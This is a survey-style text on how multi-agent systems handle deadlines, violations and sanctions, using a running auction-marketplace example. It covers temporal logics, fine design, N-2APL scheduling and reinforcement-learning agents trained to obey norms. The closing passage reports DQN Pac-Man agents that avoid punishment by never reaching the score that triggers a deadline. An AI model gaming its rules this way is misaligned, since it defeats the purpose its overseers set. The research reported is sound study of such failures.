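When a deadline passes and the agent has not complied, the duty may end or continue. Governatori and colleagues give an example of each. A baker who has not delivered a wedding cake by the wedding no longer has to deliver it, since the guests will have no use for it. A customer who has not paid an invoice within thirty days still has to pay. Dignum and colleagues draw the same contrast between submitting a conference paper, which has no effect if done late, and paying a traffic fine, which is still required after the deadline.

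Whether a duty persists or lapses after its deadline depends on its purpose. A seller in the marketplace wants the money as much on day 10 as on day 3, so the winner's duty to pay should persist. But if the item is a concert ticket, the seller's duty to deliver it should lapse when the concert is over, and another remedy must replace it. In the wedding example, the remedy is release from payment. If the couple order a cake on day 0 for a wedding on day 12 and it never comes, then under the rules of Governatori and colleagues the violation is reported on day 12 and the couple no longer have to pay from day 13.

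The rules are written in a temporal defeasible logic, in which a rule supports a conclusion unless contrary evidence defeats it. Each duty holds over an interval. The duty to deliver the cake ends no later than the wedding, while the duty to pay an invoice lasts until payment. Governatori and colleagues chose a defeasible logic because it can distinguish exceptions from violations. For example, a clause giving winners an extra day over a bank holiday could override the marketplace's general rule, so that a winner who paid on day 4 would not count as late.

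Hindriks and van Riemsdijk handle the difference more simply, by listing the norms whose duties end at the deadline. However, a norm blocks itself from applying again only while its duty is in force, so a listed norm can apply again after the deadline if its trigger still holds. If the duty to leave the building lapsed at minute 10 and the alarm was still ringing, the norm would give anyone still inside another ten minutes. The violation would remain on record, but to avoid this extension, a duty with a lasting trigger should normally persist past its deadline.

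### A classification of deadlines

Persistence is one of four parameters in the typology of Governatori and colleagues. The others are whether the norm is an obligation or a permission, whether it concerns achieving a state or maintaining one, and whether it has an explicit sanction. Each parameter has two values, which gives sixteen combinations, and they consider nine of these meaningful.

| Norm | Explicit sanction | Persists | Example |
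|---|---|---|---|
| Obligation to achieve | yes | yes | Pay an invoice within 30 days or owe a fine as well |
| Obligation to achieve | yes | no | Deliver a wedding cake before the party or lose the payment |
| Obligation to achieve | no | yes | Pay an invoice within 30 days, with no fine |
| Obligation to achieve | no | no | Arrive before dinner |
| Obligation to maintain | yes | no | Keep a positive balance for 30 days or have the account blocked |
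| Obligation to maintain | no | no | Keep a positive balance for 30 days |
| Permission to achieve | no | no | Return a product within 30 days |
| Permission to maintain | yes | no | Have a negative balance for up to 30 days, then pay 10% interest |
| Permission to maintain | no | no | Have a negative balance for up to 30 days |

The auction rule belongs in the first row. Most of the missing combinations are maintenance obligations or permissions that persist after their deadlines, which Governatori and colleagues exclude because they define such norms as ending at their deadlines. They also exclude explicit sanctions for permissions to achieve something, since a customer who keeps an unwanted product, for example, has broken no rule.

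People nevertheless say they "must" return a product within thirty days. Governatori and colleagues explain this as practical reasoning, like that of a traveller who must catch the 22:05 because it is the last train to Rome. A permission to maintain a state is different because an earlier obligation usually comes back into force when the permission expires. A customer whose balance is still negative on day 31 may therefore be violating the earlier obligation to keep it positive.

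The yacht contract was a small test of the typology. It contained both achievement and maintenance obligations, and most had explicit sanctions. The exceptions were harbour rules on noise, waste and safety, where the implicit sanction was removal from the marina. None of the achievement obligations lapsed at the deadline. One contract cannot show how common each type is, but this result suggests that letting obligations persist after the deadline is a sensible default for an operator whose norms mostly concern payment.

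A duty can also persist for a limited time after its deadline. Suppose the marketplace fines a winner after day 3, keeps demanding the price until day 14, and then offers the goods to the second-highest bidder. The table has no row for this case, although the underlying rules could express it with an interval that ends on day 14. Running such rules automatically is harder. According to Soldà and colleagues, temporal defeasible logic still had no implemented theorem prover in 2025, and they designed their own logic so that existing solvers could process it.

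### Continuous time and the interval between checks

Many logics of deadlines treat time as a series of discrete steps. Real time is usually modelled as continuous, or at least dense, so there is another moment between any two moments. A dense timeline has no next moment, so a definition that refers to "the next state" does not work unchanged. In *Specifying Deadlines with Continuous Time Using Deontic and Temporal Logic*, Dignum and Kuiper (1998) found that their framework for discrete time could not solve the problems that dense time introduces. They replaced it with one in which time is dense and branches into different possible futures, and could then define all their earlier types of deadline again.

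Hindriks and van Riemsdijk combine the two approaches. They use real numbers for times, but a run is still a sequence of separate states. At each step, either the state can change while the time stays fixed, or time advances and the state stays the same. A deadline can therefore pass between two states, in which case the violation appears only in the later one.

How late a violation is reported depends on how often the system checks. Suppose the deadline is day 3 and the winner never pays. A platform that checks every two days, starting on day 0, reports the violation on day 4, while one that checks weekly reports it on day 7. Daily checks also report it on day 4, because a winner who has not paid at the exact moment of the deadline is not yet late. In general, if checks are Δ days apart, the report can come up to Δ days after the deadline, even if the monitor makes no mistakes. Hindriks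 and van Riemsdijk recommend matching the longest gap between states in the model to the frequency of the real checks.

The delay need not make the fine unfair if the platform calculates it from the recorded deadline rather than the day of the report. Late payments made between two checks are a greater risk. If the winner pays at noon on day 3, twelve hours after the deadline, a monitor that checks only the current balance on day 4 will not detect the violation. The timed model shows the violation because the clock must reach noon, with the price still unpaid, before the payment can change the state. To detect such violations, the platform has to store the time of each payment.

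When checks are infrequent, a deadline based on a condition is easier to miss than one based on a date. Any check after day 3 can establish that day 3 has passed, but a condition such as "the buyer is at the door" may be true for only a few seconds. A monitor that looks into the store every ten minutes could miss it, unless someone records that the buyer has left.

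## What a violation is and what a sanction does

A deadline makes it possible to judge whether an agent has complied, and a sanction gives that judgement a consequence. Tinnemeier and colleagues introduced a form of norm that contains both. In the notation of Alechina and colleagues, a conditional obligation has the form (cond, O(φ), d, san) and a conditional prohibition has the form (cond, P(φ), d, san), where:

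- cond is the condition that detaches the norm, such as an agent winning an auction
- φ is the state that the agent must bring about (O) or avoid (P)
- d is the condition that serves as the deadline
- san is a statement that becomes true when an agent violates the norm, such as "the winner owes a fine"

The marketplace's payment rule is (won, O(paid), three days over, fined). Its ban on sellers bidding for their own goods is (auction opens, P(own bid), auction closes, fined). The model has no clock, and each deadline is a condition rather than a number of days, as it was in Hindriks and van Riemsdijk's triple.

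### When a state violates a norm

Once an obligation is detached, the agent violates it if the run reaches a state where d holds before it reaches one where φ holds. The agent violates a prohibition if φ comes before d.

To express this in symbols, the logic needs two words about the past. "Previously φ" (X⁻¹ φ) means that φ held in the state just before this one. "φ since ψ" (φ S ψ) means that ψ held now or at some earlier point, and φ has held in every state after that point up to the present. With ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or" and ¬ for "not", a state ρ[i] violates the obligation exactly when this holds there:

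> d ∧ ¬φ ∧ (X⁻¹((¬φ ∧ ¬d) S (cond ∧ ¬φ ∧ ¬d)) ∨ cond)

It violates the prohibition exactly when this holds:

> φ ∧ ¬d ∧ (X⁻¹((¬φ ∧ ¬d) S (cond ∧ ¬φ ∧ ¬d)) ∨ cond)

The part before the bracket describes the present state. For the payment rule, it means the three days are over and the price has not arrived. The bracket, which is the same in both formulas, means a duty is still open. Either the norm's condition holds in the present state, or it held earlier and neither φ nor d has occurred since.

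The ¬φ inside the bracket matters when φ is a momentary event. Suppose "paid" is true only in the state in which the money arrives. If a winner pays on day 2, "paid" is false again on day 3, and without the ¬φ the formula would count the winner as a violator even though the payment was on time.

The survey in Villata's special issue added X⁻¹, the step back to the previous state, to correct the 2013 version of the formulas. In that version, the "since" clause also covered the present state, so d had to be false in the same state in which the first part of the formula required it to be true. Read literally, the 2013 version allowed no violation of an obligation detached in an earlier state unless its condition held again at the deadline.

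Under both formulas, an action in the same state as the deadline is not a violation. A winner whose payment arrives in that state has complied, and so has a seller who bids in their own auction in the state where it closes.

### Four winners

Suppose each state shows the marketplace at the end of a day. "Won" is true only on day 0, "three days over" is true from the end of day 3 onwards, and "paid" remains true once the money has arrived. Four winners then have the following histories:

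| End of day | Pays on day 2 | Pays on day 3 | Pays on day 4 | Never pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | duty begins | duty begins | duty begins | duty begins |
| 1 | duty open | duty open | duty open | duty open |
| 2 | paid, duty obeyed | duty open | duty open | duty open |
| 3 | no duty | paid, duty obeyed | violation, fine | violation, fine |
| 4 | no duty | no duty | paid, no duty | unpaid, no duty |
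| 5 | no duty | no duty | no duty | unpaid, no duty |

The second winner pays in the deadline state itself, so "paid" is true there, the condition d ∧ ¬φ is false, and there is no violation. The third and fourth winners both violate the norm at the end of day 3. In the timed framework of the previous section, the violation did not appear until day 4, but the same winners are late in both models.

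On day 4, the three days are over and the fourth winner still has not paid, but the formula gives no new violation. The bracketed condition is false because "won" is no longer true and d already held on day 3.

### Why the present state is not enough

In the five-state model, the state after payment does not show who paid late. A state does not always show who owed anything, either. By the end of day 3, neither an agent that lost the auction nor a late winner has paid, and "won" is false for every agent, so the monitor has to go back to day 0 to tell the two apart.

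According to the survey in Villata's special issue, the part of the run that ends in ρ[i] determines whether ρ[i] violates the norm. The platform therefore never has to look ahead. It can impose the fine at the end of day 3, and a payment on day 4 does not make that fine a mistake.

Designers can avoid the search through the past by storing its result in the present state. In the survey's library example, having a late book counts as a violation, and this violation counts as a reason for a fine. Each rule refers to a single state, but the rules work only because another part of the system has already compared the date with the loan and marked the book "late". A marketplace could likewise mark every unpaid lot as overdue at the end of its third day.

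### One fine, however late the payment

Alechina and colleagues annul a duty in the state after the agent has obeyed or violated it, unless the same norm is detached again in that state. So neither late winner still has a duty to pay on day 4, as the last rows of the table show. Oddly, each of their runs contains one violation and one fine, although one winner pays a day late and the other never pays.

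Suppose the price is 100 euros and the fine is 10. The winners who pay on days 2 and 3 spend 100 euros each, the one who pays on day 4 spends 110, and the one who never pays the price spends 10. A larger fine would give a winner more reason to pay before the deadline. By day 4, however, the winner owes the fine whether or not it pays the price, so even a fine of 1,000 euros gives it no further reason to pay the price.

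The same thing happens with prohibitions. If the opening of the auction detaches the ban on sellers bidding in their own auctions, a seller who bids once pays a fine and the ban lapses, so the seller can bid again in the same auction without a second violation. Here the operator can change the condition from the event "the auction opens" to the lasting fact "the auction is open". The ban is then detached in every state until the auction closes, and each bid by the seller is a new violation.

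### Keeping the debt alive

One remedy for the payment rule is to let the duty persist after the deadline, as Hindriks and van Riemsdijk do. This preserves the debt but adds no pressure to settle it, because the duty no longer has a deadline ahead of it.

A growing fine does add pressure. The operator can create one within the four-part form by changing the condition to "won and not yet paid", which remains true until the winner pays. Since d also remains true after day 3, every later state without payment is a new violation. A winner who pays on day n, after day 3, incurs n − 3 fines, so one who pays on day 10 owes seven fines, or 70 euros, on top of the price.

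This method can impose too many fines because the model counts states, not days. If the platform recorded a new state every hour, a winner who had not paid would incur twenty-four fines a day. The operator can prevent this by adding "it is midnight" to the condition. The operator could instead calculate a single fine from the recorded deadline, but would then have to choose a date for charging winners who never pay.

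The other remedy is a secondary obligation, which comes into force when the agent violates the first one. Logicians call such a pair a contrary-to-duty norm. The survey in Villata's special issue gives a chain of three obligations, in which a customer must pay an invoice within 7 days, or else pay it with 5 percent interest within 15 days, or else with 10 percent interest within a month. In the notation for such chains, a ⇒ b ⊗ c means that if a holds, the agent must do b, and if it fails to do b, it must do c. For a price of 100 euros, the winner would owe 100, then 105, then 110. Each step has a new deadline, so until the last step, an agent that misses one deadline still has another violation to avoid.

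After the last step, the winner again has nothing more to lose, so the chain should end in a measure that does not need the winner's cooperation, such as offering the goods to another bidder or closing the account.

Whether the operator can write such a chain with four-part norms depends on the version. The 2013 definition separates statements about the environment from statements about sanctions, and allows only the former in a norm's condition. The 2018 survey drops this restriction, so the sanction of one norm can be the condition of another:

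- (won, O(paid), three days over, fined)
- (fined, O(price and fine paid), ten days over, suspended)

A winner that pays on day 4 and settles the fine the same day now spends 110 euros and keeps its account. A winner that never pays violates the second norm at the end of day 10 and loses its account.

### From a violation to its sanction

In the framework of Alechina and colleagues, every violation of an enforced norm triggers its sanction immediately, without anyone having to impose it. This makes it easier to prove properties of a system, but in a running marketplace a program has to collect the fine, and the operator may want to make exceptions.

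Yan, Nardin and colleagues (2024), in *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions*, compare how programming languages for norms represent sanctions. In N-2APL, a sanction is a change to the environment and is written into the norm, while in NoA and NPL it is a further obligation on some agent. Yan and colleagues think that a sanction should depend on the circumstances as well as on the violation. They extend NPL with separate sanction rules, which have their own conditions and can be named in a norm.

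In their example, an agent called Alice has three seconds to achieve a goal. If she fails, the norm calls a sanction rule, which creates a fine of 20 unless Alice is in an emergency. The fine does not collect itself. It triggers a second norm, which gives an agent called Bob two seconds to apply it, multiplied by ten in the example, so that Alice loses 200. If Bob fails, another rule orders his removal from the system. (Duties on enforcers come up again in the section on detection.)

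If Alice violates the norm in an emergency, the violation still counts, but no sanction follows. A marketplace could treat winners whose bank has broken down the same way, recording their payments as late but charging no penalty. Changing the deadline instead would remove the violation, and with it the seller's grounds for complaint.

### Fines, bans, ratings and repairs

*Classifying sanctions and designing a conceptual sanctioning process model for socio-technical systems* (Nardin, Balke-Visser and colleagues, 2016) argues that research on governing these systems has covered norms well, but not sanctions. Its typology defines a sanction broadly, as a negative or positive reaction to the violation of an expectation or to compliance with it. A fine for late payment is a negative reaction to a violation, and a discount on fees after ten punctual payments is a positive reaction to compliance.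 Yan and colleagues' language supports both, because a norm can call a sanction rule when an agent fulfils the norm or fails to.

According to Yan and colleagues, the purpose of the typology is to identify which types of sanction are better at reducing violations or increasing compliance. Among the negative reactions to a late payment, four common kinds differ in what they change:

| Sanction | What it changes | What it depends on |
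|---|---|---|
| Fine | The winner has less money | The platform can reach the winner's funds |
| Loss of access | The winner cannot bid for a time | The winner wants to bid again and cannot return under a new name |
| Bad rating | Other agents may refuse to deal with the winner | Other agents read ratings and act on them |
| Repair | The winner must put right what it did | The damage is still reversible |

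Suspending an agent works even when its account is empty and a fine would have no effect. A suspension also makes further violations impossible while it lasts, so it amounts to regimentation applied to a single agent. But an agent built to buy one painting loses nothing by being suspended from later auctions, because it would not have taken part in them anyway.

A rating differs from the other three because the platform only publishes information, and the harm to the winner comes from how other agents use it. The operator therefore cannot predict how severe the sanction will be. It may hardly affect a winner whose sellers accept everyone, but exclude another winner from the market entirely.

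Of the four, only repair is aimed at the damage rather than the violator. Mellema and Dignum list repair and punishment as separate components of a norm, along with the conditions that activate and deactivate the norm, the condition for fulfilment or violation, and the deadline. If someone drops rubbish in a plaza, the repair is to pick it up, and Mellema and Dignum suggest that punishment may then be unnecessary.

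The survey in Villata's special issue gives a privacy example with a similar structure. A rule forbids anyone to collect personal information without a court's authority, but destroying the information before accessing it excuses the illegal collection. The survey treats this as weak compliance, or a small violation that would deserve a small sanction. Someone who collects the information and keeps it commits a full violation.

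Repairing a violation has its own time limit, since destroying the information after reading it is too late. In the marketplace, a winner who misses the payment deadline can repair the violation by paying the amount due plus something extra for the delay. A seller who has not delivered a concert ticket in time can only return the money.

### Punishment, compensation and price

Suppose a winner pays a day late and the seller has to spend 4 euros on storage. The platform might take 10 euros from the winner as a punishment, but if it keeps the money, the seller is still 4 euros worse off. It might instead make the winner pay the seller 4 euros as compensation, or demand both, for a total of 14 euros. The seller's loss determines the amount of compensation, but a punishment can be larger or smaller than the loss, and can be due even when nobody has lost anything.

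The platform might instead sell the winner an extra day of credit for 10 euros. The winner's account would then show the same deduction as under the fine, but there would be no violation.

Alechina and colleagues liken ordinary sanctions to fines or taxes. The four-part norm cannot by itself distinguish being fined from being charged for an extra day. A model that contains only the deduction represents both in the same way, and an agent that only compares costs will also treat them alike.

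Buying an extra day has no further consequences for the customer, but a violation can also lower a rating, trigger a secondary obligation, count towards a suspension or entitle the seller to cancel, and any of these can continue after the winner pays the 10 euros. An operator that charges for late payment and attaches no other consequence to it is in practice selling extra days, whatever it calls the charge. This may be acceptable if sellers get a share of the money and don't mind waiting. If the operator wants punctual payment, though, it has to record violations separately from the money it collects for them.

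### Keeping count of repeated violations

Mellema and Dignum's labels for violations provide such a record. Each entry contains the norm, the agent, the time the duty began and the time the agent violated it. Violations by acting, such as littering, and by omission, such as not paying, have separate entries. A winner who misses the deadline for one lot on day 3 and for another on day 8 therefore has two entries, so the platform can distinguish the second offence from the first, which remains on record.

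Under this definition, a recurring duty, such as paying rent by the end of each month, is violated at a deadline if the number of deadlines so far exceeds the number of payments plus any violations already recorded. If two months have ended and the tenant has paid once, with no earlier violation recorded, there is a violation. If the tenant paid twice before the first deadline, there is none, because the second payment covers the second month. Counting earlier violations prevents one missed month from producing a new violation at every later deadline.

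If an agent repairs a violation or is punished for it, the logic adds a statement of when this happened, and the statement that the violation occurred remains true. Repairs are counted too, so if an agent litters twice and then picks up rubbish once, the repair settles the older violation and leaves the newer one outstanding.

Because violations stay on record permanently, a norm triggered by the condition "there is a violation on record" would keep creating new duties forever after the first offence. Mellema and Dignum therefore check whether the time of the violation is the present time, which is true only in the state where the violation occurs. In the plaza, each new piece of litter activates the duty to clean up once, and repairing that violation ends the duty. In the marketplace, each missed payment could activate a duty to pay the price with interest, and payment would end it.

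The logic still handles overlapping duties poorly. It recognises an obligation only if no new violation of the same norm can occur before the deadline. As a result, a tenant has no obligation to pay June's rent until May's deadline has passed or the tenant has paid for May. Mellema and Dignum accept this, saying that their framework covers only currently relevant obligations. This does little harm for rent, since the months come one after another. But a bidder that wins one lot on Monday and another on Tuesday has two debts at once, and the logic would not recognise the second until the bidder had paid the first or defaulted on it. The operator could avoid this by giving every lot its own norm, but would then have to manage forty norms on a day when forty auctions close.

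## When a deadline and a sanction change an agent's choice

Suppose the winner of an auction can earn 6 euros by holding on to the price for a few extra days and investing it elsewhere, and suppose it cares only about its own money. (Some agents comply without sanctions, and some comply less once there is a fine, as the next section explains.) The operator could publish the payment rule in four versions:

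| Rule | What happens if the winner delays | Result of delaying |
|---|---|---|
| Winners must pay | Nothing, because there is no violation | gains 6 |
| Winners must pay within three days | The platform records a violation | gains 6 |
| Winners must pay or owe a fine of 10 euros | The fine never falls due | gains 6 |
| Winners must pay within three days or owe a fine of 10 euros | The fine falls due after day 3 | loses 4 |

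Only the fourth rule makes delay unprofitable. The deadline in the second rule helps an agent that already intends to comply, because the agent can plan around the date, but a self-interested winner has no reason to respect the deadline, since there is no penalty for missing it. The fine in the third rule has no effect, however large, because there is never a day on which the winner has failed to pay.

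An agent's expected loss from a violation is the size of the sanction multiplied by the chance that it falls due. For an achievement obligation, this loss is zero if there is no sanction, or if there is no deadline and the sanction therefore never falls due. A self-interested agent has a reason to fulfil such an obligation on time only if there is both a sanction and a deadline. A prohibition requires only a sanction, and a charge that grows every midnight requires no final deadline.

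### How large the sanction has to be

The table assumes that the platform always charges the fine and charges it at once. Real platforms miss some late payments and take time to collect. To allow for this, let

- g be what the agent gains by violating the norm
- s be the size of the sanction
- p be the chance that the platform applies it
- δ be the agent's discount factor, the value today of one euro that arrives one period later
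- k be the number of periods between the gain and the sanction

An agent that complies gains and loses nothing. An agent that violates the norm gains g now and loses s with probability p after k periods, so on average the violation is worth g − pδᵏs. The agent does better by complying exactly when

> p · δᵏ · s > g

For the winner with 6 euros to gain and a discount factor of 0.9, the condition gives these results:

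| Fine | Chance of paying it | Delay | Expected cost | Does the winner pay on time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | one half | none | 5.00 | no |
| 15 | one half | none | 7.50 | yes |
| 15 | one half | three periods | 5.47 | no |
| 17 | one half | three periods | 6.20 | yes |

If the platform collects at once, any fine above 12 euros works. A delay of three periods raises the minimum to about 16.50 euros. The value of p depends on how well the platform detects violations and collects fines, which a later section discusses, but the agent acts on its own estimate of p. A new bidder that has never heard of anyone paying a fine may act as if p were close to zero.

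The time before the deadline can also count as delay. Suppose the winner decides on day 0 to spend the price on something else, which earns it 6 euros immediately but leaves it unable to pay on time. If the deadline is n days away, a fine of 15 euros that the platform applies half the time has an expected cost, valued on day 0, of 7.5 × 0.9ⁿ. That is 6.75 euros for a deadline of one day, 6.08 for two days and 5.47 for three, so the fine deters the winner with a two-day deadline but not with a three-day one. As n grows, the expected cost approaches zero, so a very distant deadline gives this agent hardly more reason to pay than no deadline.

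### Risk-averse agents and agents that cannot pay

Under the condition, an even chance of losing 12 euros counts the same as a certain loss of 6, but a risk-averse agent prefers the certain loss. In one common model, such an agent maximises the average square root of its wealth instead of its average wealth.

Suppose the winner will have 10 euros left if it pays on time. If it pays late, it will have 16 euros, or 5 if it is fined 11. Assume that the chance of a fine is one half and that the winner's utility is the square root of the money it has left. Paying on time then has a utility of √10, or about 3.16, and paying late has an expected utility of ½√16 + ½√5, or about 3.12, so the winner pays on time. A risk-neutral agent would pay late, because the 6 euros it gains by doing so exceed the expected fine of 5.50 euros.

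For this winner, any fine above about 10.60 euros is enough. If it had 1,000 euros left instead of 10, the minimum would be 11.98 euros, almost the same as for a risk-neutral agent. This is because the amounts at stake would be small compared with its wealth. An operator that does not know how cautious the bidders are should not rely on risk aversion to make up for a low fine.

Poverty has the opposite effect. If the platform can reach only w euros of the agent's money, the smaller of s and w replaces s in the condition. With w = 8 and an even chance of paying, the expected cost is at most 4 euros, however large the fine. To change the agent's choice, the operator would have to collect from more than three in four late payers or use a non-monetary sanction, such as a suspension.

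A large fine can compensate for poor detection only if the agent can pay it. If the platform catches one late payer in ten, the fine has to exceed 60 euros, which some bidders may not have. If the platform delays collecting the fine, an agent can also empty its account first.

### How an N-2APL agent schedules its obligations

An agent that applies the condition needs a number for every gain and loss. A programmer may only be able to supply a ranking, and the agent also has to find time for everything it decides to do. Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2012), in *Programming Norm-Aware Agents*, designed the language N-2APL for agents with these limits. N-2APL extends 2APL, in which a programmer describes an agent by its beliefs, goals and rules for choosing plans.

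An agent is norm-aware if it can deliberate about its goals, norms and sanctions before choosing a plan. It may violate a norm and accept the sanction if this serves its interests better. For example, a conference reviewer with a family emergency may miss the deadline for a review, even though the conference puts late reviewers on a blacklist.

When a norm creates a duty, the organisation sends the agent the state to achieve, the deadline and the sanction. The agent adds the state to its goals and gives it a priority based on how important it is to avoid the sanction. It places no value on compliance itself. A programmer can make the agent "social" by ranking every obligation above its own goals, or "selfish" by ranking every obligation below them. A social agent fulfils all the obligations for which it has feasible plans, while a selfish one may, in the worst case, incur every sanction in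 the system.

The agent then considers its plans one at a time, starting with the highest priority:

1. If a plan would violate a prohibition of higher priority than the plan itself, the agent drops it.
2. If a plan can run alongside others, the agent keeps it as long as it can finish by its deadline.
3. If a plan needs the agent's undivided attention, the agent tries to insert it into a queue ordered by deadline. It keeps the plan only if everything in the queue can still finish on time.

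The agent thus uses priorities to decide which plans to keep and deadlines to decide the order in which to carry them out. Suppose a bidder has to raise the money for lot 17, which takes one day and is due on day 3. It also wants to prepare a bid for a rare painting, a higher-priority task that takes two days. If the painting's auction closes on day 4, the agent raises the money first and finishes both tasks by day 3. But if preparing the bid takes three days and the auction closes on day 3, the agent has time only for the painting, so it drops the payment and accepts the fine.

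This agent will not pay on day 4 either. N-2APL agents drop any plan that would finish after its deadline because, once they miss an obligation's deadline, they incur the sanction even if they finish the plan later. To get the price, the marketplace has to send the agent a secondary obligation.

In N-2APL, one higher-ranked goal outweighs any number of lower-ranked sanctions. Raising a fine from 10 to 15 euros therefore has no effect unless it moves avoiding the fine above one of the agent's goals in the ranking. The agent also ignores the chance of escaping a fine, because it treats every sanction as certain.

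### What "norm-aware rational" means

Alechina and colleagues call an agent perfectly norm-aware rational if it commits to an optimal set of plans, meaning the feasible set with the most high-priority plans or, if priorities are numbers, the highest total priority. Finding this set is NP-complete, so no known method stays fast in every case as the number of plans grows. Even if all the plans have the same deadline, the agent still faces the knapsack problem of packing the most valuable items into a bag of limited size.

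They therefore adopt a weaker standard. An agent is norm-aware rational if it can finish all the plans it keeps on time, and if at least one of these statements is true of every plan it leaves out:

- The plan could not meet its deadline even on its own.
- The plan does not fit together with plans of equal or higher priority that the agent has kept.
- The plan violates a prohibition of equal or higher priority.

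A norm-aware rational agent can still choose badly. Suppose it has three debts, all due on day 3 with the same fine. One takes three days to settle and the others take a day each. The best choice is to settle the two quick debts and pay one fine. But an agent that settles the slow debt and pays two fines is also norm-aware rational, because settling the slow debt leaves no time to settle either of the quick ones.

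The N-2APL algorithm meets the weaker standard in a time that grows with the square of the number of plans. It relies on several assumptions:

- Priorities form a ranking.
- The agent knows in advance how long each plan takes.
- Prohibitions have no deadlines.
- A plan needs undivided attention either from start to finish or not at all.
- Plans that need undivided attention can run alongside those that do not.
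- The agent can carry out several actions in its environment at the same time.

Alechina and colleagues prove that relaxing any of the last four assumptions either makes the decision intractable or leaves the agent no longer norm-aware rational. The assumption about prohibitions significantly restricts the marketplace example, where the ban on sellers bidding for their own goods ends when the auction closes. If a prohibition has an end date, an agent can avoid the sanction by waiting until then, so some plans have an earliest start as well as a latest finish. Scheduling with both kinds of limit is intractable in general.

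### Planning when penalties add up

Shams and colleagues use numbers instead of a ranking. Their agent generates plans, adds up the values of the goals each one achieves, subtracts the penalties for the norms it violates and chooses a plan with the highest total. In their earthquake example, running a hospital is worth 25, organising a survivors' camp is worth 18, and each violation of the ban on building a shelter too soon after a shock costs 5. They compare three plans:

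| Goals achieved | Violations | Value of the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | none | 25 |
| Hospital and camp | two | 25 + 18 − 5 − 5 = 33 |
| Hospital and camp | none | 25 + 18 = 43 |

The agent chooses the third plan. If that plan were unavailable, it would choose the second and accept both penalties. It would choose the first only if each penalty exceeded 9, because the two together would then outweigh the camp's value of 18. This is the compliance condition with p = δ = 1, since the penalties are certain and the agent does not discount them.

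In N-2APL, by contrast, two penalties that each rank below the camp could never together outweigh it. N-2APL agents also choose among plans that a programmer wrote in advance, while Shams and colleagues' agent constructs its own. In *Introducing Norms into Practical Reasoning Agents*, Panagiotidi (2014) also uses norms when constructing plans, translating them into temporal logic and then into restrictions on the paths a planner can compute. Shams and colleagues criticise an earlier planner by Panagiotidi and others for checking the norms after every action, which requires a lot of computation. They also prefer to compare the value of whole plans, since the benefit of a violation may come much later than the penalty.

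To compare whole plans, the agent has to know which norms each plan violates. Shams and colleagues therefore assume that every deadline falls before the plan ends. Otherwise, a plan that ended on day 2 would leave undecided whether the agent obeyed a norm to pay by day 3. They mention that undecided norms could instead all be counted as obeyed, or all as violated. In the marketplace, the first option would let the agent plan to spend the payment money on something else on day 2 without penalty, and the second would penalise it while it still had a day to pay.

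### Agents that learn from punishments

A reinforcement learning agent learns by trying actions and receiving numerical rewards and punishments. It gradually finds a policy, or rule for choosing actions, that earns the highest total reward, usually with later rewards discounted. It often trains in episodes, which are practice runs with a beginning and an end.

De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues (2018), in *Foundations for Restraining Bolts*, showed how an authority could influence such an agent by giving it an extra reward when it satisfies a specification written in temporal logic. The name refers to a device that makes droids obey in *Star Wars*. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, adapted the method to norms by punishing violations instead. An agent complies with a conditional norm even when the norm does not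 apply, so if compliance is rewarded, the agent can earn more by prolonging the run. For example, a bidder that earned a reward for every hour without an overdue debt might never try to win an auction.

A year later, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, treated each norm as a separate objective. (MORL stands for multi-objective reinforcement learning.) They represent a norm by a formula that describes its violation. For the payment rule, the formula would be

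> F(won ∧ (¬paid U three days over))

or "at some point the agent has won, and it does not pay before the three days are over". During training, the agent receives a punishment each time it completes the violation that the formula describes.

The formula can be true only if the deadline arrives. If training episodes last two days, "three days over" is never true, so the agent never receives the punishment, however large it is. The same happens if the obligation has no deadline. The agent also can't learn from a punishment that would come after the episode ends.

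For a learning agent, the chance p in the compliance condition is therefore how often violations lead to punishment in training, and the trainer chooses the discount factor. If the sanction would always come after the episode ends, the left side of the condition is zero. A planning agent can respond to a new fine as soon as the operator publishes it, but an agent that has finished learning will not respond unless someone retrains it or builds in a way to change its norms.

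Discounting also affects which violations the agent avoids. Neufeld and colleagues prove that a policy that is optimal for every norm minimises the discounted number of violations. With a discount factor of 0.9, a violation at step 10 counts about 0.35 times as much as one at the start. The agent would therefore prefer two violations at step 10 to one immediate violation, whereas an operator counting violations equally would prefer the single violation.

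In their experiments, a simulated merchant collects wood and ore to sell at a market. One norm forbids it to enter dangerous areas, but the only way to the market leads through one. With this prohibition alone, the merchant circles near its home until the episode times out. When they add a more important obligation to reach the market before sunset, the merchant crosses the first dangerous area and arrives on time. It still avoids a second dangerous area where it could have collected more.

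According to AIhub's *IJCAI2025 distinguished paper combining MORL with restraining bolts to learn normative behaviour* (2025), designers using the 2024 version of the method had to set punishments by trial and error and retrain the agent whenever the norms changed. The newer version calculates the smallest punishments that enforce a given order of priority among the norms. For the merchant, these are 15.5 for missing the sunset deadline and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area. The less important norm has the larger punishment, presumably because the merchant has more to gain by breaking it. Designers can also suspend a norm and restore it later without retraining the agent. But the calculation for these two norms took about two and a half hours and used up to 256 gigabytes of memory.

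### Larger punishments and more complex environments

That calculation is impractical for larger problems. In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) instead tested many punishments on agents that use neural networks to play the arcade game Pac-Man. One norm forbids Pac-Man to eat ghosts, which are worth 200 points each. As the punishment rose, the agent ate fewer ghosts and its score fell, until both levelled off. With one learning algorithm, PPO, the average number of ghosts eaten per game fell from 3.6 to 0.005, and the average score fell from 1,498 to 839.

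Another norm requires Pac-Man to eat a ghost before its score reaches 100. The PPO agents missed this deadline in 73 percent of games without punishment and in less than 6 percent with it. Punishment lowered their average score only to 1,441, a much smaller drop than under the ban, because eating ghosts already earns points and the norm mainly affects when the agent does it.

The two norms conflict, and a second algorithm, DQN, handled the conflict badly. Its agents missed the deadline in 41 percent of games and ate an average of 0.09 ghosts per game. In about half the games, therefore, they neither ate a ghost nor reached 100 points, so the deadline never arrived. In some of these games, a ghost may have eaten Pac-Man before he could reach 100 points. But an agent that stays below 100 points also avoids both punishments, like Broersen's driver who never turns off. The DQN agents' average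 score was 44, compared with 1,490 without norms.

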